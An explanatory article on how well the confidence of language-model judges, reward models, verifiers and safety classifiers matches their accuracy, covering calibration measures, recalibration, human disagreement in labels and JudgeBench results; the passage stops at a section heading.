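# Calibration of language models used as judges, graders and reward models

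## What does it mean for an AI evaluator's confidence to be calibrated?

Language models now do much of the work of checking other language models. They grade test answers, pick the better of two replies, supply rewards for training, look for faulty steps in mathematics and screen messages for harmful content. A model that does any of this is an *evaluator*, and most evaluators produce a number that users read as confidence. *Calibration* is how closely that number matches how often the evaluator is right. For example, 80 percent of the verdicts that carry 80 percent confidence should be right. If fewer are right, the evaluator is overconfident.

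Two equally accurate models can differ in how well their confidence helps people find their errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one is less confident on the cases it gets wrong, a person can find its errors by checking only those low-confidence cases. If the other is equally confident in all its verdicts, a person has to check every one to find the errors.

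### The kinds of evaluator and the numbers they produce

A *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate one answer or choose between two. A judge that evaluates single answers is a *grader*. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the grader is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It receives a question, the reference answer and the answer under test, and replies YES or NO. Those replies serve as rewards during training and as marks during evaluation.

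A bare YES carries no confidence, so someone has to extract it. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this in three ways for judges that choose between answers A and B:

- They asked the judge to state its confidence along with the verdict.
- They put the same question ten times, with some randomness in the replies, and took the share of replies that agreed with the majority.
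- They read the model's internal scores (logits) for the tokens "A" and "B" and normalised them, so that p(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the two logits. The larger of p(A) and p(B) is the confidence.

A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so anyone making a claim about a judge's calibration has to specify which sense of calibration they mean.

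A *reward model* is trained on human or AI preferences to give each reply a numerical score. Developers use the score as the reward in preference training, or to select among replies. The score has no fixed range and is not a probability, but the *score gap*, the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt, can be converted into one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for training, the probability that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 is sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the replies' scores and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A gap of 1.1 gives a probability of 0.75. Adding 50 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a single reward score has no probabilistic meaning, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses the same method for judges that rate answers on a scale,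 but multiplies the gap between two ratings by a constant, fitted to human choices, before applying the sigmoid.

An *outcome verifier* scores a finished solution or its final answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to output the probability that a solution to a school math problem was correct. They then drew 100 solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest predicted probability of being correct. Many later verifiers write their verdict as text, and the score is the log probability of a token such as "Yes", as *GenSelect* (2025) describes.

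A *process reward model* scores each step of reasoning. These scores can guide beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and drops the low-scoring ones after every step. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) interprets the normalised score as the chance that continuing from that step will lead to a correct answer. That chance depends on which model continues the solution, but the process reward model does not receive this information.

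A *safety classifier*, or guard model, decides whether a prompt or reply is harmful, so that a chat service can refuse the prompt or block the reply. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested guard models that produce a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The probability comes from the logits of those two words, normalised as they are for a judge's A and B.

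### The definition

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard formal version. An evaluator is perfectly calibrated if

P(right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

What counts as "right" depends on the kind of evaluator. For a grader with a reference answer, it is whether the answer being graded is correct. For a reward model, it is which of two replies a person chooses, and it is harder to say what the probability should match when people disagree. For a process reward model, it is a future event, such as whether the solution will reach a correct answer. Confidence can also be reported in two ways, as the probability that the answer is correct or as the probability that the grader's verdict is right. A grader that gives an answer a 0.1 chance of being correct has 0.9 confidence in the verdict "incorrect". A calibration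 check can use either number, as long as it uses the same one throughout.

Calibration does not require high accuracy. An evaluator that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated. One that always reports certainty and is right 95 percent of the time is miscalibrated, though it is usually the better evaluator.

Calibration depends on the cases being judged as well as on the model, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) show with a simple example in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. A judge gives half of all answers a 1/4 chance of being correct and the other half a 3/4 chance. In the first domain, these scores match the share of answers that are correct in each group. In the second, three quarters of the low-scoring answers are correct and only a quarter of the high-scoring ones. Half of all answers are correct in both domains, and the spread of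 scores is identical, yet the average gap between confidence and truth is 0 in the first domain and 1/2 in the second. A judge that is well calibrated on mathematics questions may therefore be poorly calibrated on code or essays.

### Three measures

The three measures in common use each need only two values per case, the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the evaluator was right and 0 if it was wrong.

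*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the cases into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for probability forecasts, is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the probability the evaluator gave that its verdict was right, and y is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. *Log loss*, or negative log-likelihood, is the mean of a penalty that equals −ln p for a right verdict and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

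For example, a judge might give 100 verdicts a confidence of 0.9 and get 70 right, and give another 100 a confidence of 0.6 and get 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. For the Brier score, the first group adds 70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9² = 25 and the second adds 60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6² = 24. The total of 49, divided by 200 verdicts, gives 0.245. The log loss is 0.719, and almost half of it comes from the 30 wrong verdicts given with 0.9 confidence.

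ECE is the easiest to read and the easiest to distort. Its value shifts with the choice of bins, and estimates from finite samples are biased. The Brier score and log loss are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that an evaluator gets the best expected score by reporting the true chance. For the Brier score this takes one line. If a verdict has a true chance q of being right and the evaluator reports p, the expected score is

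q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at p = q. Log loss has the same property but punishes confident errors without limit. A wrong verdict at 0.99 costs 4.6 in log loss, while no single verdict can cost more than 1 in the Brier score.

Developers seldom publish calibration measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration measures.

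### Calibration and ranking

Evaluators also differ in *ranking*, the ability to give higher confidence to their right verdicts than to their wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

Temperature scaling shows how far apart ranking and calibration are. It is the simplest *recalibration map*, a function fitted on labelled examples that turns raw confidence into better calibrated confidence:

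g(s) = sigmoid(logit(s)/T), where logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)).

The single parameter T is the temperature, usually chosen to minimise log loss on the labelled examples. The map takes the T-th root of the odds. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1), 0.8 becomes 0.67, 0.6 becomes 0.55 and 0.5 stays the same. Temperatures above 1 reduce overconfidence by pulling every confidence towards 0.5.

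The function g changes every probability except 0, 0.5 and 1, but it is strictly increasing, so g(s₁) > g(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂. The AUROC depends only on this order, so it stays the same. Yes-or-no verdicts based on a threshold of 0.5 don't change either.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested temperature scaling on six open general-purpose models acting as content moderators. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1, Mistral, Gemma-2 and OLMo-2 families. All six were overconfident. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and they cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions. Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85 percent of the harmless items. A small model trained specifically as a judge in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) was close to calibrated before scaling and needed a temperature of only 1.75. Recalibration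 methods that can reorder cases seem to reorder them little in practice. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) compared 17 recalibration methods on language-model judges, including some that were not strictly increasing. Fourteen significantly reduced the judges' error, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after recalibration.

A single temperature cannot correct every pattern of error. In the worked example, T = 2.6 lowers the 0.9 group's confidence to 0.70, which matches its accuracy, but it also lowers the 0.6 group, which was already correct, to 0.54. ECE therefore falls from 0.10 to 0.03 rather than to zero. More flexible maps exist, but they need more labels.

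Now consider an evaluator that reaches the same 200 verdicts and reports its average accuracy, 0.65, for every one.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.719 | 0.555 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 (the first row, perfectly recalibrated) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.642 | 0.555 |
| 0.65 every time | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.647 | 0.5 |

The constant evaluator has zero ECE and beats the uncorrected judge on the two proper scores, yet it is useless for sorting cases. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives a formula that explains this by splitting the Brier score into two parts. The calibration part averages the squared gap between each reported value and the accuracy behind it, which for the judge is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. The refinement part averages accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the reported values, which for the judge is ½ × 0.21 + ½ × 0.24 = 0.225.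 Recalibration can remove the first part but not the second, which shrinks only when the evaluator separates easy cases from hard ones. The judge's refinement part is slightly smaller than the constant's. Similarly, a weather forecaster who announces the yearly rate of rain every morning is calibrated, and *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) uses this case to argue for also judging forecasts on their *sharpness*, or information content.

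Real evaluators show a milder form of this. Among the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 0.127, but missed 54 percent of the harmful items.

### Which uses need a ranking and which need probabilities

*Best-of-N* means drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, as Park and colleagues also note for beam search. A badly calibrated verifier can therefore be an excellent selector, and a strictly increasing recalibration map cannot improve a poor one because it keeps the order the same. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 (the August 2025 version) score four answers to each of 5,000 user prompts. The scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but much of it came from agreement about which prompts had drawn good answers in general.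 Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and picking the top score captured only 21 percent of the gain that perfect selection would bring over a random pick. The judge used about 20 distinct scores, so two thirds of the pairs were ties, which no recalibration map can break.

Thresholds are different because they weigh the number against how bad each kind of error is. If letting a harmful message through is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a service should block a message whenever 10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11, where p is the evaluator's confidence that the message is harmful. This rule makes sense only if messages given confidence p turn out to be harmful about a fraction p of the time.

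Deferral, where the evaluator passes some cases to a person, does not always require calibrated confidence. A team with reviewers for half of its cases needs only a ranking, since it sends them the less confident half. For Gemma-2-9B in Hu's test, this cut the error rate on the remaining cases from 17.3 to 8.4 percent, and temperature scaling could not have changed the result. A team that wants to accept verdicts automatically with at most 5 percent errors needs to know the error rate at each level of confidence. A developer who trains on a judge's verdicts and weights each label by its confidence needs this too. In the worked example, the developer would weight the 0.9 group as if 10 percent of its labels were wrong, when the true figure is 30 percent.

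Park and colleagues decide how many solutions to draw for a problem from the chance p that each attempt succeeds. Drawing log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) solutions, rounded up, gives a chance of at least C that one or more are correct. For C = 0.95, if a process reward model reports p = 0.5, the formula gives 5 attempts. If the true chance is 0.2, the problem needs 14, and at least one of 5 attempts succeeds only 67 percent of the time.

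A ranking can replace probabilities in deciding which candidate answers to check, if each check has a cost but is reliable, such as running a program against hidden tests. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, prove that the lowest-cost policy checks a candidate when its probability of passing, given its score, exceeds a break-even threshold. That policy requires knowing the probabilities, but they also give one that uses only the order of the scores. It draws increasingly large pools of candidates and checks the top ones. Its expected cost is at most 154 times the optimum, provided that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. The guarantee is loose, but on programming problems the policy's cost was 5.5 times lower than that of the smallest fixed budget that solved the same problems. The policy doesn't need calibrated scores because each check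 reliably shows whether a candidate solves the problem, but a judge of essays has no such check.

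## What should an evaluator's confidence match when people disagree?

To measure calibration, someone has to decide what counts as a right verdict. For a school math problem this is easy. When people compare two replies to a request for advice, they often disagree, and there are three targets that the confidence could match:

- *Objective correctness*: whether the verdict is true, whatever people think of it.
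- *The majority view*: whether most people would give the same verdict.
- *The share of people who hold each view*: a confidence of 0.6 in reply A should mean that 60 percent of people prefer A.

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer reply A to reply B, and a judge picks A with 0.95 confidence. Over many pairs like this one, the judge always agrees with the majority, so measured against the majority it is only 5 points underconfident. A randomly chosen person agrees with it only 60 percent of the time, so measured against that person it is 35 points overconfident. If the question was which reply is accurate, the judge is wrong if A contains a false statement that most readers missed.

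The choice of target also determines what an evaluator learns. When people split 60 to 40 on a pair of responses, a judge gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 1 for the preferred response if it is scored against the majority label, and 0.6 if it is scored against a randomly chosen person's label. A developer who trains or recalibrates a judge on majority labels therefore teaches it to report near-certainty on such pairs.

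In practice the majority label comes from a panel of raters, often a small one, and a small panel can easily miss the majority view of the population. For the same 60-to-40 pairs, the judge's apparent calibration depends on the size of the panel:

| Source of the label | How often the label is A | The judge's 0.95 is |
|---|---|---|
| One random person | 60% | 35 points too high |
| Majority of 3 people | 65% | 30 points too high |
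| Majority of 5 people | 68% | 27 points too high |
| Majority of 101 people | 98% | 3 points too low |

### The argument against majority labels

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that ECE is the wrong measure for tasks on which people inherently disagree. They imagine an "oracle" classifier whose probability for each label is exactly the share of people who choose it. Its top prediction is always the majority label, so its accuracy against the majority is 100 percent. Its confidence is lower than that wherever people disagree, and ECE counts the difference as miscalibration. To bring its ECE to zero, the oracle would have to give the majority label a probability of 100 percent on every item, and its output would no longer show the disagreement.

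They tested this on part of ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people per item judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On one item, which said that an elderly woman is crafting a design on a loom, 35 people said it follows that she is sewing, 34 said it contradicts this and 31 said neither. The oracle had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that they fine-tuned for the task, had an ECE of 0.14, and temperature scaling cut this to 0.03. The oracle was therefore the worst of the three by this measure, even though it reproduced the human votes perfectly. The effect is unusually large here because the makers of ChaosNLI chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. It would almost disappear on items with near-unanimous answers.

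Baan and colleagues propose comparing the classifier's probabilities with the human votes on each item. Their strictest measure is

DistCE = ½ Σ |f_c − π_c|,

where f_c is the probability the classifier gives to label c and π_c is the share of people who chose it. For the judge that reports 0.95 on a 60-to-40 pair, this is 0.35. They also propose checking whether the classifier is as undecided as people are, measured by entropy, and how often it puts all the labels in the same order as people do. Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but only lowered its average DistCE from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items than before matched the human votes closely.

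The oracle looks miscalibrated because one number is used for two quantities, the chance that a given person prefers A and the chance that most people do. An evaluator that knows people split 60 to 40 in favor of A can truthfully report 0.6 for the first and nearly 1 for the second. ECE against majority labels is a fair test of a number meant as the chance that most people prefer A, but it is misleading if the number is meant as the share of people who do.

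A reward model can correctly predict the average share of people who prefer a response and still be wrong on every pair. For example, it might predict that 70 percent of people will prefer the first response in every pair, when people favor it 90 to 10 in half the pairs and split 50 to 50 in the other half. The model is then calibrated against the choices of randomly selected people, but off by 20 points on each pair. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) describe the same averaging effect in predicted rankings. They want calibration to help distinguish consensus from disagreement, which this reward model cannot do because it makes the same prediction for every pair.

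Checking average calibration takes only one rating per item, from a randomly chosen person, while checking calibration on individual items takes many ratings of each. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use average calibration as the target for the probability a judge gives to each possible rating.

### Training evaluators on the distribution of views

In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained judges to reproduce the distribution of human ratings. They took the judge's probabilities from the logits of its rating tokens and measured the mismatch by KL divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of people who chose rating i and qᵢ is the judge's probability for it. A perfect match gives 0. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the divergence is 0.56 for a judge with 0.95 confidence in A and 2.1 for one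 with 0.999 confidence.

The training loss combined this divergence with a smaller term for predicting the most common label. Because a few votes give only a rough estimate of the true shares, the training procedure also shifted the shares slightly at each step, in whichever direction made the judge's predictions look worst. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were as follows, with accuracy against the most common human label in brackets:

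| Dataset | Untrained | Trained on the most common label | Trained on vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.08 (83.1%) | 0.72 (92.6%) | 0.31 (93.0%) |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 1.77 (83.5%) | 0.74 (89.2%) | 0.23 (89.0%) |
| SummEval (summaries rated 1 to 5) | 4.94 (22.7%) | 0.74 (45.8%) | 0.52 (46.6%) |
| MT-Bench (choices between replies) | 3.36 (62.0%) | 0.83 (63.0%) | 0.68 (63.6%) |

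Training on vote shares barely changed accuracy, so a test of agreement with the majority would have missed the improvement. GPT-4o, tested without this training, had divergences of 1.16 to 2.82 on the four datasets.

The improvement over single-label training was smallest on MT-Bench, where some comparisons have only one human rating and therefore no distribution to learn. Without the shifting step, training on vote shares did no better there than training on single labels (0.831 against 0.833). The gain on MT-Bench may therefore come from softening extreme labels rather than learning how people disagree. The only baselines were the untrained and single-label models, so it is unclear how much temperature scaling alone would have achieved.

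Newer models still predict disagreement poorly. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra to predict how the 100 annotators had voted on 3,113 ChaosNLI items. Its error, a DistCE of about 0.24, was three times the difference between two random halves of the annotators. RoBERTa's error four years earlier was similar, at 0.26, although on a different set of items. GPT-5.6-terra's stated confidence in its predictions averaged above 90 out of 100 and did not track its errors. Lail wanted to separate cases where a judge lacks information from cases where experts really disagree, so that experts label only the first kind.

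Even perfect calibration of a reward model does not protect minority views. If 60 percent of people prefer reply A and 40 percent prefer reply B, a calibrated reward model scores A about 0.41 higher than B, since sigmoid(0.41) = 0.6. Best-of-N selection will still choose A every time, so the people who prefer B never get it.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a small weighted set of reward models instead. Each model votes for the reply it scores higher. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if the weighted share of votes for each reply matches the share of people who prefer it. For example, if 60% of people prefer reply A, three of five equally weighted models should score A higher. Developers would then train one policy per reward model. They could show users answers from several policies, let users choose a policy,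 or pick one at random according to the weights.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of models proportional to 1/ε is enough to keep the mean squared error below ε, however large the population. Opinion polls work for a similar reason. If each of k models copied the preferences of a randomly chosen person, the vote share would have a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). A mean squared error of 0.01, or about 10 percentage points on a typical pair, would need 25 models. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even in simple cases, so Halpern and colleagues add models one at a time and train each on the errors that remain.

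Halpern and colleagues trained sets of eight models, based on Llama-3-8B, on each of four datasets. Three datasets had human raters, and the fourth, PersonalLLM, used scores from models. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible result for a single model that votes 0 or 1 on each pair. This is a low bar, because on a 60-to-40 pair the 0-or-1 model has a squared error of at least 0.16, while an ordinary reward model can report 0.6 through the sigmoid and have no error. The experiment therefore does not show that a set of models gives better probabilities than one well-calibrated model. The advantage of a set would be in the variety of policies, which the researchers tested only indirectly, by showing that the reward models ranked sampled replies differently.

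### When several ratings are defensible

Vote shares can also be misleading because one person may find more than one rating reasonable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* attributes this to ambiguity, when the instructions leave out context that raters need, or to vagueness, when a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined.

For example, raters might have to say whether a comment is toxic, and 60 percent might answer Yes. Those raters may firmly believe it is toxic, while the other 40 percent firmly believe it isn't. Or all the raters may find both answers defensible, and 60 percent happen to pick Yes. A judge that answers No contradicts most of the raters in the first case and none of them in the second.

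Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, recommend asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. They compared this with the usual method of making raters pick one answer, using nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen using the forced-choice ratings performed up to 31 percent worse than those chosen using the fuller ratings, partly because people and models resolve doubtful cases differently. If raters tend to answer No when unsure and a judge tends to answer Yes, they will seem to disagree even when they are equally unsure.

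An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that forced choices cannot reveal which answers raters find reasonable unless the options cover every case, for example by including "Maybe". A better target for a grader's confidence might therefore be the share of people who would *accept* its rating. In the toxicity example, 60 percent would accept Yes if views are firm, and 100 percent would if everyone finds both answers defensible.

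### The case for a single label

Vote shares are the wrong target for an evaluator's confidence when a question has a factual answer. If 40 percent of raters accept a faulty proof, a verifier should not give the proof a 40 percent chance of being correct. Baan and colleagues limit their objection to tasks with inherent disagreement, and note that one human judgment per item is enough when a task is unambiguous.

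Researchers can sometimes create the relevant fact themselves. The safety lab Apollo Research (2026) inserted failures into AI coding sessions and had models score 2,904 sessions using written rules for severity. Some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, tended to give more severe scores than others, such as Claude Sonnet and Opus. Because the failures are known and the severity scale is written down, it makes more sense to treat these differences as possible errors than as opinions the labels should represent.

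A company that bans threats wants to know whether a message breaks its policy, and a reviewer trained on the policy is a better authority on that than a random member of the public. Other decisions call for a majority label because they have only two outcomes. In Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters call it toxic. A service that removes comments by this rule needs an estimate of the probability that at least half of people would find a comment toxic.

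Measuring disagreement can also be expensive because it requires several annotations per item, and Chen and colleagues note that most existing datasets have only one. Halpern and colleagues say that on highly contested issues, a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than mirroring the population's views.

These arguments are strongest for mathematics, testable code and clear violations of a policy. They are weaker when the rule depends on a word like "helpful" or "toxic", because experts may disagree about how to apply it, and a single expert's label hides that disagreement.

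### Errors in the labels

Labels also contain plain mistakes, which limit what a calibration test can show. If a fraction e of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, verdicts that are truly right with probability p will appear right with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

With 5 percent wrong labels, verdicts that are right 99 percent of the time appear right only 94 percent of the time. An evaluator that correctly reports 0.99 then looks 5 points overconfident, and a recalibration map fitted on those labels would lower its confidence to 0.94. Label errors can also hide overconfidence. If the labeller and the evaluator both accept a persuasive false answer, the test counts the evaluator's mistake as correct.

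Having few raters adds error even if they all answer carefully. Halpern and colleagues show that even a perfectly calibrated set of reward models will have a measured squared error averaging p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of people who prefer one response in a pair and n is the number of raters per pair. If people split 60 to 40 and four of them rate the pair, this is 0.06, equivalent to missing the vote share by 24 points. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, allow-or-remove decisions based on a single rating differed from those based on the whole population's ratings for 30 percent of items.

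Mistakes are hard to tell from real disagreement. Guerdan and colleagues count a rating as an error if it differs from what the same person would consistently say when working carefully. Detecting such errors requires asking each person more than once because, as Lail points out, a single rating per person cannot separate that person's inconsistency from disagreement between people. In the simulations, even a 30 percent rater error rate had only a modest effect on which judge came out best, but rater error substantially distorted estimates of how common toxic content was. Labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between judges without being good enough for checking the judges' probabilities.

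## How well does a language-model judge's confidence match its accuracy?

Most tests of judges' confidence avoid the problem of human disagreement by using questions with checkable answers. On hard questions of this kind, judges from 2024 and 2025 were much more confident than their accuracy justified. The apparent size of the gap depends on how the tester measures confidence, how hard the questions are and what counts as a correct verdict.

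### Four ways to read a judge's confidence

The least expensive way to get a judge's confidence is to ask for a number from 0 to 100 along with the verdict. This adds only a few tokens and works with any commercial model, but the number may not be an estimate of correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions, state their confidence, and later choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". In four models that answered without written reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. Its AUROC for correctness was only 0.51 to 0.68. On one benchmark, Gemma 4 31B reported a confidence of 100 more than 98 percent of the time. Kumaran's models were answering questions rather than judging other models' answers,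 but the findings may also apply to judges because a verdict is also an answer to a question.

Reading the probability of the verdict token takes one forward pass and no extra text, but it requires the model's logits, which many commercial services don't provide. In Kumaran's test, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80.

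The method breaks down when a judge reasons in writing before its verdict. If r stands for a piece of reasoning the judge might write, its overall chance of choosing answer A is

P(A) = Σ P(r) × P(A | r),

summed over all possible r. By the time the verdict token comes, the judge has already written one particular r, which usually ends by naming the better answer. P(A | r) is then close to 0 or 1. It measures whether the verdict follows from the reasoning, when what matters is whether the reasoning is right. If 70 percent of the possible reasoning favors A, the token probability will be near 1 for A in seven runs out of ten and near 1 for B in the other three. It will almost never be 0.7.

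Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tested seven judges that reason before giving a verdict. For four of them, confidence based on token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.51, which is about chance level. The best of the seven reached 0.64.

Repeated sampling avoids this problem by running the judge several times and counting the votes, which in the example gives about 0.7. It works with any model, but ten runs take ten times as much compute as one. The estimate is also coarse, because a judge with a 90 percent chance of choosing A will choose it in all ten runs 35 percent of the time. And because votes measure consistency, a judge that makes the same mistake in every run gets full confidence. Votes can also understate a judge's accuracy. On pairs of solutions to math problems, Qwen-32B was right 96 percent of the time, yet the votes had an ECE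 of 29 percent. Overconfidence can account for at most about 4 points of that, because the judge was wrong only 4 percent of the time, so nearly all of it was underconfidence.

A *linear probe* estimates confidence from the judge's hidden state, the list of several thousand numbers that a layer of the model computes at each token, rather than from what the judge writes. Radharapu and colleagues took the hidden state from a middle layer at the last token, multiplied each number by a learned weight, added up the results and clipped the sum to between 0 and 1. They fitted the weights on 4,000 verdicts with known labels by minimising the Brier score, which directly rewards well-calibrated probabilities. Their prompt also told the judge to express any doubts in its reasoning, which gave the probe more to detect. A probe adds almost no computation to each verdict, but it requires labelled verdicts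 and access to the model's internals, and developers may have to retrain it when they retrain the judge.

### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is the usual test set for judges on hard questions. It contains 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to questions on academic knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Each pair has a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question, as determined by automatic checks. Because one model wrote both answers, differences in style do little to help a judge tell which is right.

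Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on these pairs and measured their confidence by every method except a probe. All figures are percentages, and accuracy comes from the runs in which the models stated their confidence.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4 | 11.8 | 13.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
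| o3-mini | 74.3 | 16.0 | 18.5 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 65.7 | 27.3 | 18.1 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3 | 18.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 59.7 | 31.0 | 15.1 | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.7 | 32.7 | 42.3 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 49.7 | 36.2 | 47.9 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7 | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0 | 47.4 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4 | 30.5 | 14.4 | – |
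| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9 | 57.0 | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3 | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

The more accurate judges were generally better calibrated, but even the best judge's stated confidence was off by 12 points. A model that merged the verdicts of several judges did better. Estimating confidence from agreement among ten samples improved calibration for DeepSeek-R1 and the two smaller models distilled from it, perhaps because they write long reasoning that can lead to a different verdict each time. The same method made Claude Sonnet 4's calibration look much worse. Its accuracy of 64 percent and ECE of 35 percent are consistent with an average agreement of about 99 percent, so its ten samples almost always gave the same verdict.

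DeepSeek-R1's token probabilities are an exception to the saturation argument. They had the lowest ECE in the table even though R1 is a reasoning model, and Tian and colleagues don't explain why.

Several accuracies are well below the 50 percent that guessing between two answers should give. Tian and colleagues don't say how they scored the verdicts, but JudgeBench's scoring rule would explain the figures. Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. The judge scores a point if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. If it picks a different answer each time, it scores nothing. Random guessing earns 25 percent under this rule, and a judge that always picks the first answer earns 0.

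This is a reasonable test of accuracy, because a judge whose verdict depends on the order can't tell the two answers apart. But it inflates the ECE, since the judge's confidence is about one comparison and the score is about two. If c is the share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders and f is the share on which its verdict flips, then

accuracy on a single comparison = c + f/2,

while the benchmark reports only c. The rule therefore adds f/2 to the judge's apparent overconfidence.

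Assuming Tian and colleagues used this rule, the table can be used to estimate how much it matters. Mistral-Nemo's average confidence was about 94 percent. If it did at least as well as a coin toss on single comparisons, its verdict flipped on at least 59 percent of pairs, and its overconfidence about a single verdict was at most 45 points instead of 74. If every error Qwen3-235B made was a flip, its accuracy on single comparisons would be 89 percent, which is about its average confidence, so it would hardly be overconfident. It is unlikely that every error was a flip, because strong judges also make mistakes that remain after the swap, but the ECE of 12 percent is still better read as an upper limit.

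Radharapu and colleagues got better results on a larger version of JudgeBench with 620 pairs. Their 70-billion-parameter Llama judge was right 64 percent of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 14.5 percent. In the table above, Llama-3.3-70B has an accuracy of 42 percent and an ECE of 47 percent. None of Radharapu and colleagues' eight judges had an accuracy below 50 percent, which suggests that the researchers scored single comparisons. Their prompts also had the judge reason and express doubts before its verdict, while Tian and colleagues' prompt asked for the verdict and confidence first, then the explanation. The two studies don't show how much of the difference comes from the scoring and how much from the prompt.

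### Linear probes and easy benchmarks

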